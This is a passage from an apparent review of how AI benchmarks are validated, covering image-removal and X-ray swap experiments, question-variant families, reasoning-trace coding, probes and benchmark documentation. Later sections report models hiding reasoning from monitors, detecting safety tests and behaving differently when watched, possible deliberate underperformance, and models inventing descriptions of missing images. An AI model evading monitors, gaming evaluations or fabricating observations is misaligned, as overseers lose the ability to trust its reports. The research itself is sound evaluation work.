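A researcher can find out whether test takers rely on part of an item by removing that part. Suppose an item shows a graph and asks how fast a car is going after three seconds. If reading the graph is the only way to get the answer, people who take the item without it have to guess, and about 20% of them will be right if there are five options. If accuracy stays well above 20%, some people are finding the answer without using the graph, perhaps from a clue in the wording or a memorised key. This method doesn't require observing the response process, as eye tracking does, and it tests whether answers depend on the graph rather than whether students looked at it.

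The result can be turned into an estimate. Suppose a test taker can answer a share k of the items without the missing part and guesses on the rest. If c is the chance of guessing correctly, accuracy without the part is

A₀ = k + (1 − k)c, so k = (A₀ − c)/(1 − c)

With five options, an accuracy of 44% gives k = 30%.

### Picture questions without the pictures

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks of questions about images or videos, three of them medical. It then repeated the tests with the same questions and instructions but without the images or videos. The models kept 70–80% of their original accuracy on average, and between 60% and 99% on individual benchmarks.

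The models often did not mention that anything was missing. On a separate set of 200 questions about pictures that did not exist, current models from three companies confidently described the picture more than 60% of the time on average. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, each citing details it had supposedly seen. Asadi and colleagues call such a description a mirage.

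The 70–80% figure overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that scores 70% with the scans and 50% by guessing at random without them keeps 50/70, or 71%, of its accuracy. For three of the other benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues published enough figures to calculate k, using a chance level of 25% for MMMU-Pro (four options) and 20% for the other two (five options).

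| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | k | With images, after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 31% | 67.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 33% | 68.2% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 26% | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 30% | 41.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 37% | 39.1% |
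| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 22% | 52.3% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 30% | 15.4% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 31% | 22.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 15% | 23.2% |

By this estimate, the models could answer between 15% and 37% of the questions without the picture. That is much less than 70–80%, but easily enough to raise a model's score above a pass mark. The figures also contradict the paper's stronger claim that accuracy without images was always greater than the accuracy the images added. Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images, and the images added 36.7 points. Images also accounted for more than half of its score on MedXpertQA-MM.

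Some of the cues are specific to a benchmark. Without images, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on both benchmarks the researchers tried when the instructions included the benchmark's name. The model may have seen the questions in training, or learned what answers to expect from that benchmark.

Asadi and colleagues tested how far such cues can take a model by training a small language model, with 3 billion parameters, that cannot process images. They trained it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On questions it had not seen, it beat every frontier model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is strong evidence that many ReXVQA questions can be answered from their wording alone. It is weaker evidence about how the frontier models reach their answers, because only the small model got this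 training. The radiologists had no chance to learn the patterns either.

Benchmark developers already try to screen out such questions, often by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. When Asadi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, its accuracy on all three benchmarks in the table was lower than when it wasn't told. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without the warning in 23 of 30 subjects and worse in five. The researchers suggest that a model draws on more hidden patterns when it answers as if the image were there. But the new instruction also asked GPT-5.1 to explain its choice, which may have affected its accuracy, and they tested only one model. Whatever the cause, screening by guessing will miss some compromised questions. MMMU-Pro's developers had already removed questions that text-only models could solve, and the three models could still answer about 30% of the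 rest without the images.

### Filtering out the compromised questions

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean. It gives each model in a set the whole benchmark without images and deletes every question that at least one model answers correctly. With the three models in the table, it removed about three-quarters of each benchmark, leaving 428 of 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA. Accuracy with images then fell for every model on every benchmark, except for Gemini 2.5 Pro on MMMU-Pro.

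Many of the deleted questions were probably fine. If three models guess randomly and independently among five options, at least one of them will be right on about 49% of questions (1 − 0.8³), so the filter would delete about half the questions in even a perfect benchmark.

Filtering also biases the scores downwards, because it keeps only the questions that every model answered incorrectly without the picture. A model that ignored pictures and repeated the answers it gave during filtering would score 0% on these questions, while guessing would give 20%. This makes GPT-5.1's 15.4% on MicroVQA hard to interpret. Asadi and colleagues accept that filtered scores are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the filtering.

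After filtering, Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM. These two models were then one or two points apart, which is within sampling error for about 500 questions. But GPT-5.1 had led by eight points on MMMU-Pro before filtering, and chance probably doesn't explain the loss of that lead. A certifier needs to know how good a system is, not just whether it beats another, and so would do better to report accuracy both with and without the images.

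### Swapped and partly hidden X-rays

Another drawback of removing an image is that a model may fall back on a default answer. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions, most of which ask whether a chest X-ray shows a particular finding, such as pneumonia. When they replaced every X-ray with the same photograph of a cat, three models that normally used the X-rays either declined to answer (Gemma-4-26B usually responded, "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest") or said no. Their accuracy on the questions they did answer was therefore just the share whose correct answer was no.

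The researchers relied mainly on a better test, in which they replaced the X-ray with another patient's. Suppose a system correctly answers that an X-ray shows pneumonia. Its answer should stay the same if the new patient also has pneumonia and change if not. A system that reads X-rays should therefore change many of its correct answers when the swap changes the right answer, and few when it doesn't.

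On 452 of the X-rays, a radiologist had marked the region that shows the finding. The researchers blacked out this region and, for comparison, a region of the same size elsewhere. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that changed.

| System | Swap, opposite finding | Swap, same finding | Marked region hidden | Other region hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6 | 22.3 | 29.8 | 9.6 |
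| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5 | 23.9 | 33.5 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4 | 25.7 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| Image-only classifier | 59.5 | 17.7 | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0 | 13.6 | 40.0 | 48.0 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The first four systems used the image, but when the new X-ray called for the opposite answer, they still repeated about half of the answers they had originally gotten right. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about equally often after either swap, so its changes had little to do with the finding. Its figures for hidden regions come from only 25 answers. LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question. The researchers included the remaining two, language models that received no image, for comparison.

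One of these, MedGemma-27B-text, scored 55.3% on the full set of questions, ahead of LLaVA-Med-7B (47.9%) and Mistral-Small-4-119B (46.6%). It scored 91.8% on the 452 questions with a marked region, because the finding was always present in those X-rays and the model nearly always answers yes. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on X-rays with the finding and on X-rays without it, was 49.4%, about the same as guessing at random.

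Hiding a region is a weaker test than swapping. The image-only classifier receives only the X-ray, so it must use it, yet just 6.3% of its correct answers changed when the marked region was black, presumably because it found evidence elsewhere in the picture. A system can therefore have a low figure in that column and still use the image, and Lotfinia and colleagues classified the systems by the swaps alone.

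A high figure can also mislead, because a black rectangle is unusual on an X-ray and may change a model's answer for that reason. The last column roughly shows how often this happens. Covering the marked region changed Gemma-4-26B's answer three times as often as covering another region. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the two rates differed by only four percentage points, so most of the changes may have been reactions to the rectangle.

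Swaps avoid this problem because both X-rays are real. But two patients differ in other ways, such as whether they have a tube in the chest, and a system's answer might depend on the tube instead of the disease. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest editing X-rays so that only the finding differs.

### Radiologists on the same X-rays

The X-ray study has unusually good human control data, because radiologists read some of the altered images too. On 200 X-rays, half of which showed the finding in question, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the eight systems scored between 50% and 73%.

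When the researchers hid the marked region, one radiologist changed 38% of the answers that had been correct, and the other changed 13%. The three multimodal models that used the image changed 21–28% on the same X-rays. A model that keeps three-quarters of its correct answers may therefore still be using the image, since one radiologist kept 87%. The researchers had asked the radiologists to judge from the rest of the image when the rectangle covered the part they needed, and one radiologist considered only half of the marked regions accurate.

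The choice of X-rays can change whether people or models score higher. On another 80 X-rays, all with the finding present, the majority answer of three radiologists was right 76% of the time. The language model without images scored 84%, and LLaVA-Med-7B, which always answers yes, scored 100%. The first version of *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, from June 2026, covered nine systems and reported that a text-only model's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from a radiologist's. The revised version, with eight systems and the balanced set of 200, reports that both radiologists beat every system.

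### Repeats and close variants

Another kind of experiment keeps the whole item but changes details that should make no difference. A student who understands why a car and a truck exert equal forces on each other should still know that the forces are equal when the car speeds up. Yasuda and colleagues used sub-questions to check this kind of understanding on the Force Concept Inventory.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model has to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout but the same underlying logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).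 A model gets credit for a family only if it answers each of the four questions correctly four times, for a total of 16 correct answers.

The best five of 18 models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but on the stricter measure they got credit for an average of 85.8% of families. GPT-6.2 Astra was the best on both measures, with 97.8% of questions and 92.4% of families. The weakest model got credit for 18.6% of families.

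Part of a drop like this is simple arithmetic. If a model answers each question correctly 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get 16 in a row right only 0.97¹⁶ = 61% of the time. The best models did much better than that, so their mistakes must be concentrated in a minority of families. This helps anyone testing them, because a weakness that recurs in the same kind of task is easier to find than one that appears at random.

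Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 31% of wrong answers involved misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% involved miscounting objects. Only 58% of the questions include an image, so visual errors are disproportionately common. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual errors than with text errors, as was the case for GPT-5.2 on the drone item in the relativity inventory.

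The scores don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. That makes their exam good for finding weaknesses, but a certifier who wanted a failure rate for some job would need a representative sample of that job's tasks.

People also make mistakes. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, and their average accuracy was 90.8%, below the best models' accuracy on a single try. We can't infer from this average how people would do on the stricter measure. They would complete only about 21% of families if their mistakes were independent, but far more if each person tends to fail on the same few tasks.

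There is a little evidence that people repeat their mistakes. In an experiment for *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), 70 people answered everyday reasoning questions, such as where Chicago is in relation to Ali if Ali faces the city and then turns right. The researchers later repeated the questions each person got wrong, and found moderate consistency between the two answers. They did not repeat the questions people got right, so the experiment does not show how often people switch from a right answer to a wrong one. A few students in the flight physics study made that switch when the same sub-item appeared twice.

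### Changing the options of a text item

Researchers can alter items without pictures in similar ways, such as by hiding the question and showing only the options. If accuracy stays above chance, the test taker can identify some correct answers from the options alone, perhaps because the correct one is worded more carefully or because the test taker has memorised them.

Another experiment replaces the correct option with "none of the above". A model that works out the answer should choose the new option, while a model that looks for a familiar answer will tend to pick a distractor. But a fall in accuracy after this change does not prove that the model relied on memory. In interviews about the CNOT item, students were reluctant to choose "none of these" even after rejecting every other option. A model might also avoid "none of the above", perhaps because it is seldom the right answer in the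 tests the model was trained on. A fairer comparison would use three versions of each item: the original, one that replaces a distractor with "none of the above", and one that replaces the correct option. The second version shows how much adding "none of the above" affects accuracy when the correct option is still present.

Supplying part of the solution can be more informative than removing part of the item. For example, Polverini and Gregorcic described the graph in the lift item in words, which showed which step ChatGPT could not do. Removing the graph would have shown only that ChatGPT needed it. Neither kind of change reveals how a model carries out a step; researchers try to learn that from the model's internal activity.

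### When answering from the text is legitimate

Some correct answers without an image are a sign of skill. A doctor who reads that a patient smokes heavily and is coughing up blood has a good idea of the diagnosis before looking at the scan. The models may have inferred some of their answers to medical questions in this way. If the test is meant to measure diagnostic skill, deleting such questions would make it worse.

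Asadi and colleagues reasonably reply that the developers of these benchmarks meant to measure visual understanding, and that a model should ask for a missing image instead of inventing one. If the claim is that a system can read scans, a correct answer from the text alone is a false positive, even if the inference is sensible. Reading the scan also matters in practice, because the text suggests what is usual for such patients, and a scan is most useful when a patient differs from the norm. Swapping X-rays tests whether a system detects such differences.

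People exploit cues too, which is another defence of the models. Test-wise students eliminate absurd options, and some work backwards from the answers. But if doctors could also answer 30% of the questions in MedXpertQA-MM without the pictures, a high score would be weaker evidence that doctors can read images, too. Asadi and colleagues did not test people on the questions with the pictures removed, so nobody yet knows whether the models used clues that doctors would miss or made the same inferences that doctors would.

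## Reasoning text and internal activity as records of how an AI system answers

Swapping an X-ray can show that a model's answer depends on the image, but not how the model used it. With students, researchers study this through process data such as eye tracking. Eye tracking isn't possible with a language model, but testers can collect three other kinds of record.

| Record | Closest human counterpart | Who can collect it |
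|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text, the steps a model writes before its answer | Thinking aloud | Anyone, if the developer shows the full text |
| Computation used, in tokens, time or actions | Response time | Anyone who runs the test |
| Activations, the numbers a model calculates between input and output | A brain scan | The developer, or anyone if the model is open |

Comparing a model's reasoning text to a student's speech is a little misleading, because a student's speech accompanies their thinking, while a model's written steps become part of the input for the next step. Reasoning text can therefore serve as scratch paper as well as a report.

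### Coding reasoning text like an interview

Zhang, Jin and Xue (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Analysis Using Large Language Models for Interpretable Q-Matrix Construction*, adapted the think-aloud method to find out which skills an item requires. Developers of tests that report a separate result for each skill need a Q-matrix, a table with a row for each item, a column for each skill, and a 1 wherever the item requires the skill. Experts usually fill it in but rarely write down their reasons.

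The researchers used fraction subtraction items and four skills: subtracting fractions, simplifying, separating whole numbers from fractions, and borrowing. They asked a model to solve each item step by step and label every step with the skill it used. A step that only mentioned a skill did not count. They gave the item a 1 for each skill that appeared as a label on at least one step. They then compared each item's row of values with the experts' row and read the steps wherever the two disagreed.

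One item was 4 5/12 − 2 7/12. Three models borrowed first, giving 3 17/12 − 2 7/12, then subtracted to get 1 10/12 and simplified to 1 5/6. GPT-4o mini subtracted 7/12 from 5/12, got −2/12, and then borrowed. The table row was the same for all four texts, so neither the row nor a correct answer would have shown the difference in method.

On ten items that required all four skills, GPT-4o mini labelled every skill on eight but answered only five correctly, so a model can name all the right operations in its text and still give a wrong answer. The other three models labelled every skill and answered all ten items correctly. The models also left out skills that an item did not need. On six other items, they each got at least 23 of the 24 entries right, while a model that always listed every skill would have got 15.

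Results were worse on 11 items from a published test. The tables built from labelled steps agreed with the experts' table on 81% of entries on average, compared with 88% when the models filled in the table directly. But 73% of the experts' entries are 1, so a table of all 1s would have scored 73%, and the tables built from Claude Haiku 4.5's labelled steps scored no higher.

The steps helped explain the disagreements. Some arose because the experts had classified items by type, while the models responded to the actual numbers, which sometimes made a skill unnecessary. In others, a model performed an operation inside a step it had labelled as something else. The experts may also have made mistakes. Two statistical methods, applied to the answers of 536 people, suggested changing three of the experts' entries from 1 to 0, and two of the three were skills the models usually left out.

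The labels were unstable, so a test developer would need to code many runs. On average, 41% of a table's entries changed at least once in 100 runs, even though three of the four models answered at least 98% of the items correctly. The wording of the prompt also affected the labels. Each model had in effect coded its own transcript, and no second rater checked it. Zhang and colleagues sensibly treat the text as a claim to check against other evidence. That is also the safest way to read the false positives that researchers coded on the relativity inventory.

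### Lin's argument about the wrong kind of process

Even a perfectly coded text may describe a different process from the one people assume when they interpret the score. Lin (2027) calls this mechanistic substitution in *From Prompts to Constructs*. If a person agrees with "I feel anxious in social situations", a psychologist assumes the answer comes from something in the person that evaluates threats. A language model may agree because such words often occur together in its training data. Highly consistent answers would not show which process produced them, because familiar wording could also make a model consistent.

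This is convincing for anxiety, which is partly a feeling, but harder to apply to physics. Lin contrasts human processes with next-token prediction, but a language model produces all its answers by next-token prediction, right or wrong, so the contrast cannot identify the false positives. It is more useful to ask whether an answer came from applying Newton's third law, recalling the item or using a cue in the wording.

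Experiments can sometimes answer that kind of question. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hu and colleagues, who ran interventions on five mathematical tasks and found that models relied mainly on similar cases from training instead of applying a general rule, even when the models wrote out their steps. The models were older, but the study shows that researchers can test for a specific substitute process.

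Lin also argues that the evidence needed depends on the claim. Someone who uses a model to classify texts may need to show only that it does so accurately and reliably, while someone who claims that the model explains human thinking needs evidence about its internal processes. Using a model to check the loads on a bridge is closer to the first case, although evidence about its internal processes would still help to find rare errors that a trial might miss.

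### How well the text reflects the computation

Reasoning text can leave out steps the model carried out internally and include steps that had no effect on the answer. Earlier research that Zhang and colleagues review found that some written steps are decorative and that how much the answer depends on the text varies with the task and the model's size. A tester can check whether the answer depends on an important step by making that step false and letting the model continue. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have relied on the step, or it may have noticed the error and silently corrected it.

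Recent models can leave much more of their reasoning unwritten. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. In one test, AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). The limit for previously tested models was about six minutes. Both times are estimates of how hard the problems are for people.

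Inventory items are much shorter than competition problems. Students in the eye-tracking study averaged about 46 seconds per TUG-K item. The comparison is rough, since the tasks are of different kinds and the TUG-K requires reading graphs. Still, a current model can probably do the reasoning for many inventory items without writing any of it out. If a tester asks for an explanation, the steps in it may not be the ones that led to the answer.

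Written reasoning can still help the model. Extra reasoning helped GPT-5.2 on the pendulum item, though this does not show that every written step accurately recorded how the model reached its answer.

The ability to solve problems without written steps seems to depend partly on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, links this ability to lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

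perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i before seeing it. If a model gives every token a probability of 1 in 10, its perplexity is 10. Models with lower perplexity before further training were better at reasoning without written steps, and some changes in architecture helped too. If developers keep improving pretraining, reasoning text will probably become a less complete record of how models reach their answers.

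Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that they were poor at it. By December, AISI had found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, though they still had trouble doing so throughout very long texts. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase this control. They call both this control and the ability to reason without written steps imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor. AISI explicitly instructed models to leave content out, so its tests do not show how often models do so unprompted. There is little obvious reason for a model to hide its reasoning about a truck and a car, so for concept inventories, steps missing from the written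 reasoning are probably the bigger problem.

Reasoning text is still worth collecting. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors detected misbehaviour better when they read the text than when they saw only a model's actions, and that longer texts were typically more informative. Developers may also be able to make the text more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a training method that rewards mutual information between the reasoning text C and the output Y:

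I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H(Y) is the entropy of the output Y, and H(Y | C) is the entropy that remains once the text C is known. The training made the text more relevant to the final answer. But mutual information measures how well the text predicts the answer, and a text can predict an answer without producing it. The result also means evidence about one model's text may not hold for another model, or even for the same model after more training.

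### Tokens, time and actions

Response time means less for a model than for a student, because it depends on the hardware and on how many other people are using the model. Counting tokens avoids this problem, but tokens are not equal units of work, because a large model does far more computation per token than a small one.

A model of standard design that answers with a single letter does about the same amount of computation for easy and hard items of the same length, so nothing in this record corresponds to a student's hesitation. When the model writes out its reasoning, the number of tokens varies, but a short text could mean either that the model recalled the answer or that the problem was easy for it. Studies of experts' eye movements have the same ambiguity.

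Counting actions works better for interactive tasks. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra had to work out how unfamiliar environments behaved. On 96% of the levels, it used fewer actions than the median person tested. Action counts put people and the model on the same scale, and the low counts are evidence that the model didn't succeed by blindly trying everything. They don't measure how much computation took place between actions.

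The score also depended on the software around the model, so it reflects both. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software preserved its hidden reasoning state between requests. The second setup also condensed long conversations, which may explain part of the gap. A tester who reads only the notes may also miss something that affects performance.

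### Reading activations with a linear probe

Activations come closest to the computation itself, but a list of thousands of numbers has no obvious meaning. Researchers often interpret it with a linear probe, a simple classifier that they train on activations with known labels. If h is the list of activations and the label is yes or no, the probe calculates

P(yes) = 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where w·h means multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the results. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b. With just two activations, 2 and −1, weights of 1 and 0.5, and b = −0.5, the sum is 1 and the probability is 73%.

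Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, used this method to study models that seem to answer questions about a picture without using it. They ran each question with and without its picture. If the model gave the same answer in similar words both times, they labelled the answer it gave with the picture as "mirage-like". If its response without the picture included an objection that the picture was missing, they labelled the answer it gave with the picture as "non-mirage". These labels are only a proxy for whether the model used the picture, since it may use the picture and still reach the answer it would have guessed.

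A probe might learn only which topics produce mirages. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-4o mini reword each question four times, and looked for questions where one wording led to a mirage-like answer and another did not. Each pair had the same picture and almost the same question. As a check, they also trained a classifier on the words of the answers alone. The table shows how often each method identified the label correctly. The probe used activations from the main stream that runs through a model's layers. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

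| Model | Benchmark | Linear probe | Words alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B | VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 61.9% |
| | MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 57.7% |
| | MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | VQA-RAD | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| | MMMU-Pro | 57.8% | 54.8% |
| | MedXpertQA | 57.2% | 45.5% |

The probe's advantage on VQA-RAD, a benchmark of questions about medical scans, is fairly convincing in both models. Some of the other gaps are not convincing, because the test sets for the probes contained at most 100 answers and chance could easily explain a difference of one to three points. When the researchers trained on all the labelled answers instead of the matched pairs, the words alone beat this probe in every comparison.

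Another kind of probe used the difference between a model's activations with and without the picture, and its accuracy reached 98%. The labels also came from comparing runs with and without the picture, which makes that accuracy less impressive.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the wording of the question is enough for the model to find the answer. In the other, its activations represent something like a picture that isn't there. They measured how much the wording helps by comparing the probability of the correct answer a* after the question Q with its probability after the bare prompt "What is the answer?", written Q₀:

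PHI = log P(a* | Q) − log P(a* | Q₀)

For Ovis2.5-2B, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. With natural logarithms, the wording typically made the correct answer about 3.3 times as likely on MMMU-Pro and about a third less likely on VQA-RAD. Mirages on VQA-RAD therefore need another explanation. One possibility, which the researchers present as a hypothesis, is an imagined picture. If that is right, rewriting the questions would not remove those mirages. Separate probes for questions that do and do not seem to need a picture were no more accurate, though the hypothesis might suggest they would be.

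The study also does not show that the models use the signal that the probes found. The sound of an engine tells a listener roughly how fast a car is going, but the sound does not move the car. To test whether a model uses the signal, researchers could remove it from the activations:

h′ = h − ((w·h)/(w·w))w

After this change, w·h′ = 0, so the probe can no longer detect the signal. If the model then began to rely on the picture or to report that it was missing, that would be good evidence that the signal had contributed to mirages. Removing a random direction of the same size would be a useful control, like covering a different part of an X-ray. Ben-Levi and colleagues did not run such an experiment and call their main finding correlational. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) addresses mirages more directly by changing how models are trained, but it doesn't test whether these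 signals cause them.

Both models in the table are open, so anyone can read their activations. Someone certifying a commercial model would need the developer's help and have to train new probes for that model.

### Models that notice the test

Process data can also reveal that a model suspects it is being tested. In an AISI test before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. This threatens validity if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, and 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI found models sometimes behave differently when monitored.

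The 96% does not measure how often that happened. In its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI uses "metagaming" for reasoning about how a grader or monitor will treat an answer, and reserves "oversight gaming" for cases where the model also acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the result. A model can mention that it might be in a test without believing that it is, or believe it without acting on it. But OpenAI measures metagaming only when the model puts it into words, and a model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing anything might also notice a test without saying so.

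A small calculation shows how misleading a test result could be. Let a be the share of cases in which a model suspects a test, e₁ its error rate in those cases and e₂ its error rate in the others. Then

observed error rate = a·e₁ + (1 − a)·e₂

Suppose the model makes careless errors in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 20% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of test cases (a = 96%), its error rate on the test is 1.8%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of its ordinary work, its error rate there is 18%. The 1% and 20% figures are invented. The real rates might be equal, in which case the model's awareness of being tested would not distort the test result.

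Students also know they are being tested, and nobody considers this a flaw in a physics exam, because the exam is meant to measure what they can do when they try. A driving test is a closer comparison, because a learner who speeds when alone may keep to the limit with an examiner in the car. The examiner learns whether the candidate can drive safely but not whether they will. A model's awareness of being tested likewise matters less for the claim that it can solve physics problems than for the claim that it will check every load on a bridge carefully. That awareness could still lower a physics score if the model did badly on purpose, as people sometimes have in medical examinations for military service.

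One advantage of testing models is that testers can hide the same items among ordinary requests, give them to copies that do not remember the test, and compare the results with those from an obvious exam. The hidden items have to look realistic. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) points out that unrealistic data or tool responses can give a test away. If accuracy were the same in both settings, even a 96% awareness rate would matter little for that score. Nobody appears to have tried this comparison with a concept inventory.

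## Studies across many benchmarks

Hardly any benchmark has been scrutinized as much as the Force Concept Inventory (FCI). For most, the only evidence a certifier has is what the developers wrote about their items and how scores on different benchmarks correlate across many models.

### What developers document

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. A keyword search of 46,114 articles found 2,189 candidates. GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts made the final selection. Each article then went to one expert, who answered a fixed list of questions about what the benchmark is meant to measure, what models have to do, how the developers score the answers and what they claim about the results.

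| What the article contains | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of the construct | 78% |
| A definition that is also widely agreed | about 41% |
| Random sampling of items, at least in part | 17% |
| Only items that were easy to obtain | 12% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16% |
| Evidence or argument for construct validity | 53% |
| A comparison with people | 32% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31% |

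The 53% is generous because it includes articles whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The percentages are also rough. Two experts independently coded 46 of the articles, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean they gave the same answer for 76% of articles. The figure for statistical tests is probably among the more reliable, since that question requires little judgement. The review excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it may not describe the ones that developers now advertise most.

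Items that are easy to obtain can be a poor sample of what a benchmark should measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition taken without calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's AIME score would not predict how it handles large numbers.

### How developers wrote and checked three benchmarks

GSM8K is a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems. Paid online workers wrote them from varied prompts, and annotators checked them, resolved disagreements and got the error rate below 2%. Fang, Oberski and Nguyen (2025), in *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed BenCHmarking of Large Language Models against Human Populations*, contrast this with the approach of testing specialists, who would have started from a curriculum, had subject experts write the items, tried them on a representative sample of pupils and dropped those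 that did a poor job of separating stronger pupils from weaker ones. GSM8K's developers did not specify which school grades it covers, and Fang and colleagues found that it includes algebra but no geometry or data.

Bean and colleagues view GSM8K more favorably. They judge it generally valid for school mathematics questions and object mainly when people treat the score as a measure of logical reasoning. Both verdicts can be right, because a set of sound problems can still cover school mathematics unevenly. Models do markedly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, which suggests that contamination has raised their GSM8K scores.

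BIG-Bench Hard had more expert input. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes how 450 authors contributed 204 tasks to BIG-bench, the parent benchmark. Experts checked the problems and provided human scores. BIG-Bench Hard consists of the 23 tasks on which no language model had beaten the average human rater. Selecting tasks this way was good for finding ones that models still struggled with, but it biased the comparison with people, since some tasks probably qualified because models happened to do badly on them.

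MMLU's developers collected existing questions. Fang and colleagues complain that the sources of such benchmarks are often undocumented. If some of the questions came from carefully tested exams, good statistics on how people answered them may exist, but MMLU's users have no easy way to find those statistics.

### Which human data exist

Developers of visual benchmarks report little about the people they tested. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the reports on 101 benchmarks with questions about images. Of these reports, 52 gave no human score, and another 28 gave a score without the number of participants. Only one mentioned a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues rightly call this a gap in documentation, since the studies themselves may have been careful.

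The table compares seven benchmarks with the Quantum Computing Conceptual Survey (QCCS), the concept inventory whose developers spent years interviewing students. SciPredict tests predictions of the outcomes of scientific experiments, BabyVision contains visual puzzles, and V\* contains questions about small details in large images. The benchmark entries come from Fang and colleagues, Kearns, Kang and colleagues, *SciPredict* (2026) and *VISTA* (2026), which summarises the human studies behind ARC-AGI-3 and BabyVision. "Not reported" means that no such data appear in these sources, though someone may have collected them. "Not done" means that a source indicates that nobody did the work.

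| Test | Expert review | Human accuracy | Distractors people choose | Interviews | Process data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCCS | Six instructors | 777 students on the current version | Yes | 36, on earlier versions | Spoken reasoning |
| GSM8K | Apparently not done by subject experts | Not done on a representative sample | Does not apply | Not reported | Not reported |
| MMLU | Not reported | Online workers | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
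| BIG-Bench Hard | Yes | Human raters | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| SciPredict | Experts helped to build it | A separate group of experts | Not reported | Not reported | Written explanations, confidence |
| BabyVision | Not reported | 16 adults with degrees | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
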